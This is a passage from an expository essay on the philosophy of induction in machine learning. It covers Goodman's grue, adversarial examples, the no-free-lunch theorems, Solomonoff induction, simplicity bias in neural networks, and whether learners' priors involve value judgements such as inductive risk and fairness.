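But the result depends on the axes. If we replace the wavelength axis with a grue-to-bleen axis, the grue region becomes a single block and the green region splits in two at t. We therefore need a reason for choosing wavelength. If the reason is that our senses work that way, this is Quine's answer again, and a learner with different senses would have different axes. Even two learners with the same axes could divide the space into different convex regions, just as two languages might draw the line between green and blue in different places.

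Scorzato objects that convexity is also both too strong and too weak as a test of which theories to project. It is too strong because physics depends on concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and for these concepts it is arbitrary which points lie between which others. It is too weak because someone can build an absurd theory from convex properties alone, by combining a crude general rule with a long list of exceptions.

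### Simplicity and what we can measure

Simplicity favours projecting "green" only if we use our own vocabulary, in which "all emeralds are green" describes one colour and "all emeralds are grue" describes two and a date. In the grue speaker's language, the green hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise". Scorzato shows that any theory, however complicated, can be written as Ξ = 0 if the symbol Ξ is defined to make this possible, and no theory could be shorter in that language.

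Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, supports a partial defence. A grue speaker can define "green" once and then reuse the word. More generally, a translator program can convert programs between any two general-purpose programming languages. The length of a hypothesis's shortest description (its Kolmogorov complexity) therefore differs between them by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every hypothesis. This difference matters less as hypotheses grow to millions of symbols, so on large enough problems, learners with different vocabularies should roughly agree about what is simple.

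The defence doesn't help much with emeralds. Both hypotheses are only a few words long, so the length added by translation accounts for the whole difference between them. The defence also fails if one language can express things that the other can't, for example because the other has no word for "all". Descriptions in the two languages may then differ in length by far more than a fixed amount.

Scorzato's own proposal starts from the idea that we can choose our words freely but not what we are able to measure. A single direct measurement of a room's temperature might give 20 ± 1 °C, but never "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". Scorzato takes it as a general rule that the values a direct measurement leaves open form a convex region. He borrows this condition from Gärdenfors but applies it only to these small regions of uncertainty.

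Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour very close to t, with a clock accurate to within a minute. The reading is "green, within a minute of t". In the grue speaker's terms, it becomes "grue if before t, bleen if after", which is two separate patches. The grue speaker could draw one big patch around both, but this would make the theory less accurate, because the patch would include possibilities that the measurement had ruled out, such as a bleen stone examined before t.

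Alternatively, the grue speaker could try to build an instrument that responds to grue itself. Scorzato argues that an instrument as precise as ours would need new laws of physics and at least one new measurable quantity. The theory would also have to keep the old quantities to describe other things that remain green across t. Either way, using grue has a disadvantage that using green doesn't.

Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in its shortest equivalent formulation in any language. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and make the same quantities measurable with the same precision. Ξ = 0 generally fails the second condition, so the trick no longer makes every theory equally simple. We should then drop a theory if another is simpler and at least as accurate, or more accurate and no more complex.

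A joke conspiracy theory holds that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters have to assume that people rarely lie, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there, and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this word throughout history and science as we use "people", they would need to know whether each person in every study had claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has recorded that. "Grue" has the same problem. If we find a drawer of old emeralds long after t, and nobody wrote down when each was first examined, we can see that they are green but can't tell whether they are grue.

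Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories. The proposal doesn't show that their choices will turn out right, and emeralds could still be grue. But it does make the choice of green over grue independent of human history. A camera's sensor responds to wavelength and not to the date, whoever built it, so a machine with a camera and a clock has the same reason we do to prefer green. However, machines can have sensors that we lack, such as for ultraviolet light or magnetic fields, and their list of directly measurable quantities would then differ from ours. Extending the argument from colours to categories like chairs would also take much more work.

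### Patterns that predict well and that people don't use

Buckner argues that image-recognising networks have made the riddle a practical problem, even though nobody actually projects grue. In a well-known example, researchers added a faint pattern of pixels to a photograph of a panda. People couldn't see the change, but a network classified the new picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such a picture is an *adversarial example*, an input designed to make a network make a mistake.

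Pictures designed to fool one network often fooled others with different architectures and training data, and even produced the same wrong labels. Many researchers had at first thought that the networks had picked up accidental quirks of their training pictures, but then each network should have had its own weaknesses.

Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019, based on two experiments. In the first, they altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but a network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog as a cat. They then gave each picture the network's wrong label and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the faint patterns added to the pictures must have carried real information about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, they removed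 such patterns from the training pictures. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns *non-robust features* because a tiny change to a picture can reverse what they indicate. Several other groups then examined the result, and Buckner reports that even the initial sceptics replicated and extended it.

Buckner regards these features as predicates that work on new cases even though people don't project them. That makes them a harder case for Quine than grue was. Quine gave us some reason to trust our sense of similarity but didn't show that predicates outside it would fail, and these succeed. The features also bear on whether matching human concepts requires shared biases, because human labels alone did not give the networks human concepts. The networks learned from those labels and agreed with people about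 most ordinary pictures, but they relied partly on features that people don't use.

The parallel with grue isn't exact, because we understand "grue" and decline to project it, whereas we don't notice the faint patterns. If we could see them, we might use them too. The gap between people and networks may also be narrower than the panda example suggests. Buckner cites a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless-looking images that networks had confidently labelled. When asked to pick the label a machine would give, people did better than chance on most of the images. In another study, altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly.

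A feature can predict well without being real. Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be *artifacts*, patterns that arise from the way a system processes its input. We can work out where the sun was from a lens flare in a photograph, but the flare wasn't in the scene. Buckner used to get visual migraines when cycling through a particular forest in Germany, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw during these migraines reliably indicated that forest, even though they weren't a feature of it.

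Buckner proposes two ways of telling artifacts from real features. One is to try many different methods on the same data, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artifact of any one method. Non-robust features do fairly well on this test because they carry over between networks, although those networks are built on similar principles. The other is to intervene and see what changes. Taking medicine for the migraine would remove the jagged shapes and leave the forest as it was. If changing a feature also changes what it predicts, that is strong evidence that the feature is real.

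Even then, Buckner thinks, what counts as an artifact depends partly on what we want from the data. Most photographers consider lens flare a flaw, but the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with it to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain.

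## Can anything be learned without an inductive bias?

While "grue" is one rival to one generalisation, the *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning cover all rivals at once by counting every way the unseen cases could turn out. Cullen Schaffer published one such theorem in 1994, and David Wolpert the best-known one in 1996. On the usual reading, the theorems show that a learner beats chance only if its bias happens to suit its problem.

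### A proof by counting

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version with a very short proof. Suppose there are n possible inputs, and an unknown function gives each of them one of k labels. A learner sees the labels of m inputs and has to guess the label of another. The theorem is that exactly k^(n−m) functions fit what the learner has seen, and that for any unseen input, each of the k labels is correct under exactly k^(n−m−1) of them.

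We can prove this by counting the functions that fit. Each must match the observed labels on the m inputs the learner has seen, but it can independently take any of the k labels on each of the other n − m inputs, so there are k^(n−m) such functions. If we fix the label of one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, which leaves k^(n−m−1) functions whichever label we fixed.

In the bird example, the learner had seen the labels of 20 of the 23 items. Each of the other three could have either of two labels, so eight functions fit the examples, and four of them label the penguin a bird. The learner can't use the 20 examples to choose among these functions, because all eight give those examples the same labels.

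In another example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 gets the label 4, 8 gets 8 and 11 gets 11. Most people would guess that 0 gets 0, but 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit what the learner has seen, and they divide equally among the 19 possible labels for 0. One of them is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), if we count in a circle so that 19 is 0 again. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the formula gives the right labels there, but at 0 it gives −352, which is 9 on the circle.

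In statistical learning theory, small families of formulas are safer than large ones, because a learner that can choose from very many formulas may find one that fits by luck. This doesn't rule out the rival. It is one of 130,321 formulas of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d on this circle, but it is also one of only 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and there are just as many of the form ax + b. The theory gives us a reason to choose a small family but no way to decide which one, and someone who chooses straight lines will do badly if the rival is the truth.

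### Three bowls of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the earlier bowls. The three bowls can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. An algorithm makes a prediction for each of seven possible pasts (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

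Here are two of them. The "copier" predicts T on the first day and then repeats the previous day's result. The "contrarian" also starts with T but then predicts the opposite of the previous day's result.

| History | Copier's mistakes | Contrarian's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

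Both algorithms make no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. The same is true of the other 126 algorithms, because whatever an algorithm predicts on a given morning, one result makes it right and the other makes it wrong. Each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong therefore occurs in exactly one history.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This would apply even to *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between methods. Cross-validation holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and picks the one that does best on the held-back part. According to Wolpert, we have no more formal justification for choosing the best performer than for choosing the worst.

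### Experience can't supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that we can't learn which biases to use, such as a preference for straight lines, from past successes without already having a bias. We can treat each past problem as one example, whose input is the problem's number and whose label is the whole function that turned out to be correct. However many problems a learner has solved, every possible function is then the answer to the next problem in equally many of the remaining cases.

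They make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day brings a new number, and a creature survives only if its output equals that number. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has matched all three. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of them survives the fourth day, the same rate as on the first.

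Natural selection can therefore strengthen a bias that a population already has, but can't create one from nothing. This limits Quine's suggestion that selection explains why our sense of similarity fits nature. Ebtekar and colleagues think that life started with a bias, because molecules form some simple arrangements far more often than complicated ones.

### Is every possibility equally likely?

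All learners are right in equally many cases, but that makes them equally good only if all the cases are equally likely. This is a strong assumption. If all sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, then even after one million 1s, the next number is as likely to be 0 as 1. Past numbers give no information about future ones, so all learners do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore agree with earlier critics that the assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

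Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks some cases are more likely than others has to justify that. He also pointed out that if we average over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the cases, the algorithms again perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average treats all those assignments as equally likely, so the same objection applies to it. They see no reason to accept the burden of proof, and they doubt that it makes sense to say that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems.

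A weaker theorem holds without any assumption about probabilities. For every algorithm that uses only the data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. For example, the copier gets every bowl wrong in the history NTN, while an algorithm that predicted N, T and N would get every bowl right. So every such algorithm has a bias that makes it fail at some things other algorithms could learn.

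This doesn't make all algorithms equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting endless sequences, where for every algorithm there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some others. Some algorithms in that setting are therefore better than others, but none is best.

They also argue that many standard algorithms need more than data. A *data-only* algorithm turns data into a conclusion, whereas a *model-dependent* one also needs a model, which is a set of hypotheses that someone considers reasonable for the task. A Bayesian algorithm, for instance, updates a prior on the data, and without a prior it has no output. Theorists can prove that a model-dependent algorithm does well relative to whatever model it is given. This guarantee is a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict it.

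On this view, the bias comes from local assumptions, such as that an oatmeal's tastiness depends on its temperature and smell, and requires no general principle that nature is uniform. These assumptions need reasons too, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that those reasons may need further reasons without end. Still, two systems can share an algorithm without sharing a bias, because an engineer can give each one a different model. The two systems may then form different categories from the same data.

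### One bias for every learner

Perhaps a single bias could serve all learners on all the problems they are likely to meet. The main candidate is a preference for simplicity, measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces a given object. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, whereas the results of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself.

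Nearly all sequences, like the coin flips, can barely be compressed. Among sequences of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the sequence. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use this to explain the no-free-lunch results. Counting all data sets equally gives nearly all the weight to data with no pattern, but real data have patterns. For example, ordinary software compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data at random.

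*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns the preference for short programs into a method of prediction. If a coin flip determines each bit of a program, any particular program of L bits has probability 2^−L, so a short program is much more likely than a long one. The prior probability of a sequence of 0s and 1s is the chance that such a random program's output begins with that sequence. To predict what follows 0101, the learner compares the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

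If a rival prediction method has a program of L bits, a random program will match it with probability 2^−L, so the Solomonoff learner gives every sequence at least 2^−L times the probability that the rival gives it. Each prediction can be scored by its *log loss*, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The Solomonoff learner's total loss is then guaranteed to exceed the rival's by at most L bits, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. If L is 1,000, the excess can never be much more than 1,000 bits, even over a billion predictions.

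No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, although it looks like the universal learner that the theorems rule out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable method of prediction, there is a sequence that the method never learns but a different program predicts perfectly. We can construct this sequence by running the method and writing down, at each step, whichever bit the method gives the lower probability. Programs can approximate Solomonoff induction, but each approximation fails on a sequence of this kind. Sven Neth adds, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), that different approximations don't always converge on the same predictions.

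The choice of programming language is a further problem. As with the descriptions of "green" and "grue", switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most the length of a translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that this changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant, so Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

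But the constant can be as large as we like. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any particular sequence, we can choose two languages in which its complexity differs by any amount. Two Solomonoff learners could therefore make opposite predictions about the next thousand cases. For any two such learners, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge, although no program could generate these sequences.

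Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity is what makes the method work. The guarantee depends on giving every rival some weight, and any prior that does this has a similar guarantee. Giving short programs the most weight determines which rivals the learner catches up with soonest.

### Do neural networks prefer simple patterns?

Neural networks can learn data that have no pattern. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of pictures with random ones, and standard networks still learned nearly all the random labels. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures. Their architecture must therefore allow a vast number of functions that fit the real labels but fail on new pictures, yet training doesn't produce one of them. Many researchers think this is because networks are biased toward simple functions.

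Goldblum and colleagues tested for such a preference in several older kinds of network. They first took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into a small greyscale picture with one pixel per entry. They then trained small *convolutional networks* on these pictures. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, but here a pixel's position meant nothing. The networks still did well on new rows.

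The researchers attribute this to simplicity, using a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new cases than on its training data. The more we can compress the network, the tighter the limit. For example, if a network fits into 1,000 bits and was trained on 100,000 examples, there is a 99% probability that its error rate on new cases is at most about six percentage points higher than on its training data. For the networks trained on tables, the limit came close to their actual error.

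This shows that a network with a bias designed for pictures can still learn something quite different. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is the reason, because the theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance. A prior that favoured a different set of functions would give equally tight limits for those functions.

The next test used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The researchers built number sequences from short formulas with addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 learned from human writing, so it could have picked up its preference for simple sequences from people.

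Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of two symbols with copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, whose internal numbers were still random. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. In a million sequences of length ten, simple ones were far more common than expected by chance. The networks had not been trained on any data, so this bias toward simple sequences came from their architecture and the way engineers set the starting numbers.

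A further test, with 100,000 sequences of length 100 from each source, shows how much training adds to the bias toward simple sequences. Purely random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36, and those from untrained networks averaged about 98.0. For trained networks, the average was 60.8 in the smallest version and 46.3 in the largest. The average understates the bias of untrained networks, because simple sequences are so rare that they could become many times more common without changing it much. Still, most of the trained networks' bias came from training on human-written text. The complexity measure also detects only exact repetition, which is a small part of what we mean by simplicity.

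Newer work gives better evidence that a network's initial bias toward simple functions matters for learning. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025) of the functions networks compute when their parameters are random. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. When they changed the settings so that the networks behaved more chaotically, this bias weakened and the networks did worse on new cases.

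Researchers have also proposed explanations for where the preference comes from. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that in a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting is therefore likely to give a fairly simple function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's internal numbers small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues are more cautious, and say it remains to be seen whether the bias towards narrow networks extends to short programs in general.

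### Simple for whom?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that even if networks prefer simple functions, this doesn't yet explain why they do well on new cases. Theorems in learning theory connect good performance to the simplicity of a whole family of functions, where a simple family is one that can't fit just any data. These theorems apply equally to a small family whose members are all complicated, like the 361 cubic formulas above. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects good performance to the simplicity of a single function.

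A function's simplicity depends on how we write it down. Counting adjustable numbers doesn't solve this problem. The curves sin(ax) have only one, a, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which we can produce any pattern of positive and negative values by choosing a. If networks succeed because they tend to learn functions that are simple as the networks represent them, then the problems we give them must tend to have solutions that are simple in the same way. That is a substantial claim about the world, and calling the networks' bias "simplicity" doesn't prove it.

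Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this. They note that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in a language designed to suit it. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its *information vantage point*, instead of looking for the right language. For example, someone with no other resources has to write out all of *Hamlet* to specify its text. A computer with internet access needs only a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

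They then give the Solomonoff learner access to everything in its vantage point, including every programming language available to it, and prove a new guarantee that, apart from a small constant, a rival's lead in log loss can't exceed the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the learner lacks. A program that contained next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write it today. A further theorem shows that no short program can be expected to produce such information out of nothing. We can't be sure that the learner will predict well, but no method available to us would do much better.

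Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that no computer can carry out this version either. They also acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold if we simply count mistakes, because Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the learner gets every bit wrong, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time.

Part of Sterkenburg's critique of Solomonoff induction, which appeared some months before this proposal, still applies to it. The proof of the new guarantee again depends on giving weight to every rival, so it doesn't show that simplicity itself leads to the truth. The proposal does address the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, by making the choice depend on what the learner knows. As a result, there is no longer a single order of simplicity for all learners.

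Two learners can share a general bias toward simplicity without sharing any specifically human bias, but the simplicity bias doesn't by itself give them the same categories. A language model trained on millions of sentences about chairs can specify the category with a single word, while a machine with no record of human life might need a long description of shapes, materials and the way human knees bend. Even if both machines favored the categories that were simplest for them to describe, they could still group objects differently.

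Ebtekar and colleagues mention an image classifier that tells water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If an ideal learner with the same pictures would avoid this mistake, a better general algorithm might avoid it too. If the ideal learner would also make it, the algorithm isn't at fault, and people would have to work out which of their own assumptions or experiences led them to a better answer and give that information to the machine.

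### The same predictions from different categories

Two learners that predict everything equally well may not share categories. Suppose two learners predict which zoo animals will fly off when a door slams. One sorts the animals into birds and mammals, and remembers that penguins can't fly and bats can. The other sorts them into fliers and non-fliers. They make the same prediction about every animal, so testing their predictions can't distinguish them. If we asked which two of a robin, a penguin and a bat belong together, the first learner would choose the robin and the penguin, and the second would choose the robin and the bat.

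Solomonoff induction has a similar feature. Sterkenburg describes a theorem by which we can write the same predictors in several ways, for instance as random programs or as a weighted average over a broad class of hypotheses. We can't tell from their predictions which form is the real one. The theorem is about formulas, not categories, so the parallel is only suggestive.

For the task at the zoo, "flier" is also the simpler category because it needs no list of exceptions, so a preference for simplicity would lead a learner away from the human category. This could change if the learners also had to predict which animals grow feathers, build nests and hatch from eggs. "Bird" would then summarise many facts at once, and both learners would have a reason to use it.

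## Are the required priors value judgements?

In the zoo example, the simplest category depended on what the learner had to predict, and someone had chosen that task. Some philosophers argue that a learner's priors are therefore value judgements. If they are right, a machine might have to share our values before it could learn to categorise things as we do.

### Three meanings of "value-laden"

Philosophers of science separate *epistemic* values, which help us reach true beliefs, from *non-epistemic* ones, such as saving money or treating people fairly. Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of epistemic values, the best known, includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope and simplicity. The "value-free ideal" holds that only epistemic values should affect whether scientists accept a hypothesis, though they may choose what to study for other reasons. Brown's *For Values in Science* reports a near consensus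 among specialists that the ideal is untenable, and defends that view against recent critics.

A prior could be "value-laden" in several senses. Someone sorting mushrooms might prefer a short rule about gill colour to a long list of exceptions because short rules seem more likely to be true. That preference reflects an epistemic value. Throwing away doubtful mushrooms because getting sick is worse than eating less reflects a practical goal, while doing so because it would be wrong to risk a guest's life reflects a moral value. Showing that every learner needs something like the preference for short rules doesn't show that it needs a practical goal or a moral value.

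Even calling simplicity a value is contentious. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton objects that values are usually ends that people choose for themselves, whereas simplicity is at best a means of getting closer to the truth, and whether it works depends on what the world is like.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, looks for values in the choices of engineers rather than algorithms, since it is unclear what it would mean for an algorithm to choose. Values are among the causes of all these choices, because nobody starts a project without wanting something, so Sterkenburg asks whether values serve as *reasons*. The philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes reasons that motivate a choice from reasons that justify it. In her example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for more healthcare benefits for the elderly. The politician's motive is profit, but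 unequal healthcare might still justify the vote. Similarly, an engineer could choose a prior to please a manager, and the prior could still have a good epistemic justification. By this standard, an innate sense of similarity like the one Quine described is not a value judgement, because nobody chose it.

### From the theorems to values

Watanabe later held that concepts must merge with what *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* calls "phronetic evaluation", meaning decision-making guided by values that depend on the occasion. On this view, the mind represents the world with symbols that it forms before language, and each symbol carries an estimate of value along with its information. Goodman's suitcases illustrate this well, since the pilot and the passenger have different things to do and so group them differently. But the example supports only the claim about practical goals, because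 a pilot's interest in weight is neither moral nor political. Watanabe also didn't think that evaluation makes knowledge arbitrary, and held that science has in practice developed along a single path.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues from the no-free-lunch theorem. Earlier arguments often relied instead on cases from fields such as social science and environmental studies. Opponents could reply that the scientists involved were merely imperfect, or that more theoretical fields are different. A theorem about all learning algorithms would rule out both replies.

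*Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, a 2018 conference abstract by Dotan, defines epistemic values as rules of thumb that we presume make us more likely to choose a true theory. But averaged over all possible data sets, choosing the simplest theory does no better than choosing at random. So simplicity has no special claim to be an epistemic value, and neither does any other traditional virtue. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural way to guide the choice instead.

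Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorems give all hypotheses the same expected error. As with the bowls of oatmeal, that result requires us to treat every possibility as equally likely. Another critic of Dotan has used a version of Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example to show that doing so leads to contradictions.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If we sort them into "up to 1 cm" and "over 1 cm" and treat the two labels as equally likely, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of being in the smaller group. If we instead sort them by the area of a face, which is at most 4 cm², with one label for each square centimetre, the chance that the area is 1 cm² or less is 1/4. Sorting by volume, which is at most 8 cm³, gives 1/8 in the same way. These are three different answers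 to the same question, because a cube with sides of up to 1 cm also has faces of up to 1 cm² and a volume of up to 1 cm³. We could avoid the contradiction by choosing one description as the right one, but that would be an assumption about the cubes, and Dotan's argument is about what follows if we make none.

Sterkenburg thinks that Dotan's argument doesn't need the averaging, only the premise that data never single out a hypothesis, so that a learner needs further assumptions. But an assumption need not be a value judgement. Suppose a chemist finds that a sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape, and believes Haüy's principle, that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. The chemist will expect other samples to have the same shape, and relies on the principle to draw this conclusion because it seems to be true. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML*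 that machine learning always needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started, but this doesn't imply that it needs a goal.

We can still ask what justifies Haüy's principle, and then what justifies that. If we keep asking, we get back to Hume's problem, and Sterkenburg points out that non-epistemic values don't solve it either. Wanting all samples of the salt to have the same shape is no reason to think that they do.

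### Simplicity and a sleeping pill

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2024) asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could design a value-free algorithm for real-world use. Johnson draws on the feminist philosopher of science Helen Longino to argue that the assumptions needed to go beyond the data can't be purely epistemic.

One argument concerns how we choose between epistemic values. Kuhn's list includes agreement with accepted theories, while Longino's includes novelty. If the accepted theories have helped hide women's oppression, people who are content with that will prefer agreement and people who want change will prefer novelty, so the choice between the lists is partly political. Johnson adds that justification has to stop somewhere, and that deciding where is a practical matter. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes designers have to make such a decision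 at all.

Johnson finds another argument more convincing, that an epistemic value such as simplicity can absorb political values from its surroundings. In 1992 the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the trials hadn't accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have. Many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. Treating all patients as one category was simpler, but in Johnson's view it seemed natural because researchers treated the male body as the standard.

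The example shows that politics can affect which simplifications people notice. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is itself political, because the single dose was based on a false assumption, and someone who cared only about the truth would also have objected to it.

Johnson's other main argument, from *inductive risk*, goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. 75% accuracy might be tolerable in a program that recognises human shapes to switch on office lights, but we should demand near perfection if the program stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

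### Two foragers

Suppose two foragers have the same beliefs about every mushroom they find. The cautious one counts eating a poisonous mushroom as 100 times worse than throwing away a good one, and the relaxed one counts the two mistakes as equally bad. If a mushroom has probability p of being poisonous, the cautious forager's expected loss is 100p for eating it and 1 − p for throwing it away, so throwing it away is better if p is above 1/101. The relaxed forager compares p with 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/2. If a mushroom has a 5% chance of being poisonous, the cautious forager throws it away and the relaxed one eats it.

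There is a good case that the foragers differ only in their decisions. If a laboratory finds no poison in a mushroom that the cautious forager threw away, that forager will agree that it wasn't poisonous. Both would make the same small bets on the laboratory's results. An antidote could raise the cautious forager's threshold without changing what anyone knows about mushrooms. The penalty of 100 is also for eating a *poisonous* mushroom, so "poisonous" must already mean something other than "what I would throw away".

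Richard Jeffrey defended the value-free ideal in 1956 by suggesting that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. Rudner had already argued that anyone who assigns a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is right, and might be wrong about that too. Defenders of Jeffrey answer that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that machines may come closer than people to this ideal, but notes that most learning programs go on to classify new cases.

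The argument that the foragers have different concepts starts from the idea that a category is a set of things treated as the same for some purpose. When they make dinner, the foragers treat different sets of mushrooms as poisonous. A child who learned the word by watching what one of them threw away would learn a different boundary from a child who watched the other.

How bad different mistakes are can also change what a learner notices. Suppose two learners see the same 1,000 mushrooms, of which 50 are poisonous, and each can remember only one warning sign.

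| Warning sign | Poisonous ones missed | Good ones thrown away | Cost if poisoning is 100 times worse | Cost if the mistakes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White gills | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Red cap | 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 20 |

The cautious learner will remember white gills, and the relaxed one will remember red caps. If they find a mushroom with a red cap and brown gills, the cautious learner will eat it and the relaxed one will throw it away. They have learned different concepts from the same examples. No change of threshold can explain their choices, because the cautious learner is less careful than the relaxed one about this mushroom.

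The answer depends on how a learner stores what it knows. If it keeps its probabilities separate from how it weighs different errors, as the foragers do, changing the weights changes only its decisions. If it has limited capacity and the weights guide its training, it may form a different concept. In machine learning, the weights enter through the training objective, or *loss function*. Sterkenburg first treats the loss function as part of stating the problem, which leaves the learning free of choices about how to weigh errors, but admits that this boundary is hard to maintain in real systems.

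### When other people bear the cost

The foragers' mistakes had practical consequences, but mistakes become a moral matter when they harm other people. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that judges across the United States use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

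Such gaps are hard to remove because different ideas of fairness conflict. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, 30 of whom will reoffend, and 20 people in group B, 12 of whom will. In both groups, the label is right for 60% of the people who get it, and the program finds 60% of the future reoffenders. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend, or 40%, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10%. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a program can't make all three percentages equal across them unless it finds no future reoffenders or wrongly labels no one as high-risk.

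More data wouldn't settle which of these figures matters most. Sterkenburg suggests that a standard of fairness can be part of the learner's goal rather than an assumption that fills the gap between data and conclusion. That would keep moral values out of the prior, but they would still affect who counts as "high-risk".

Sterkenburg examines a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. To make it accurate, they designed it around what they knew about shapes, for example that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. But the training method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly, so they used the average squared error instead of a count of misread digits. The evidence didn't require that measure. Sterkenburg counts this choice, made for convenience, as a non-epistemic judgement but leaves open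 whether convenience belongs with ethical and social values.

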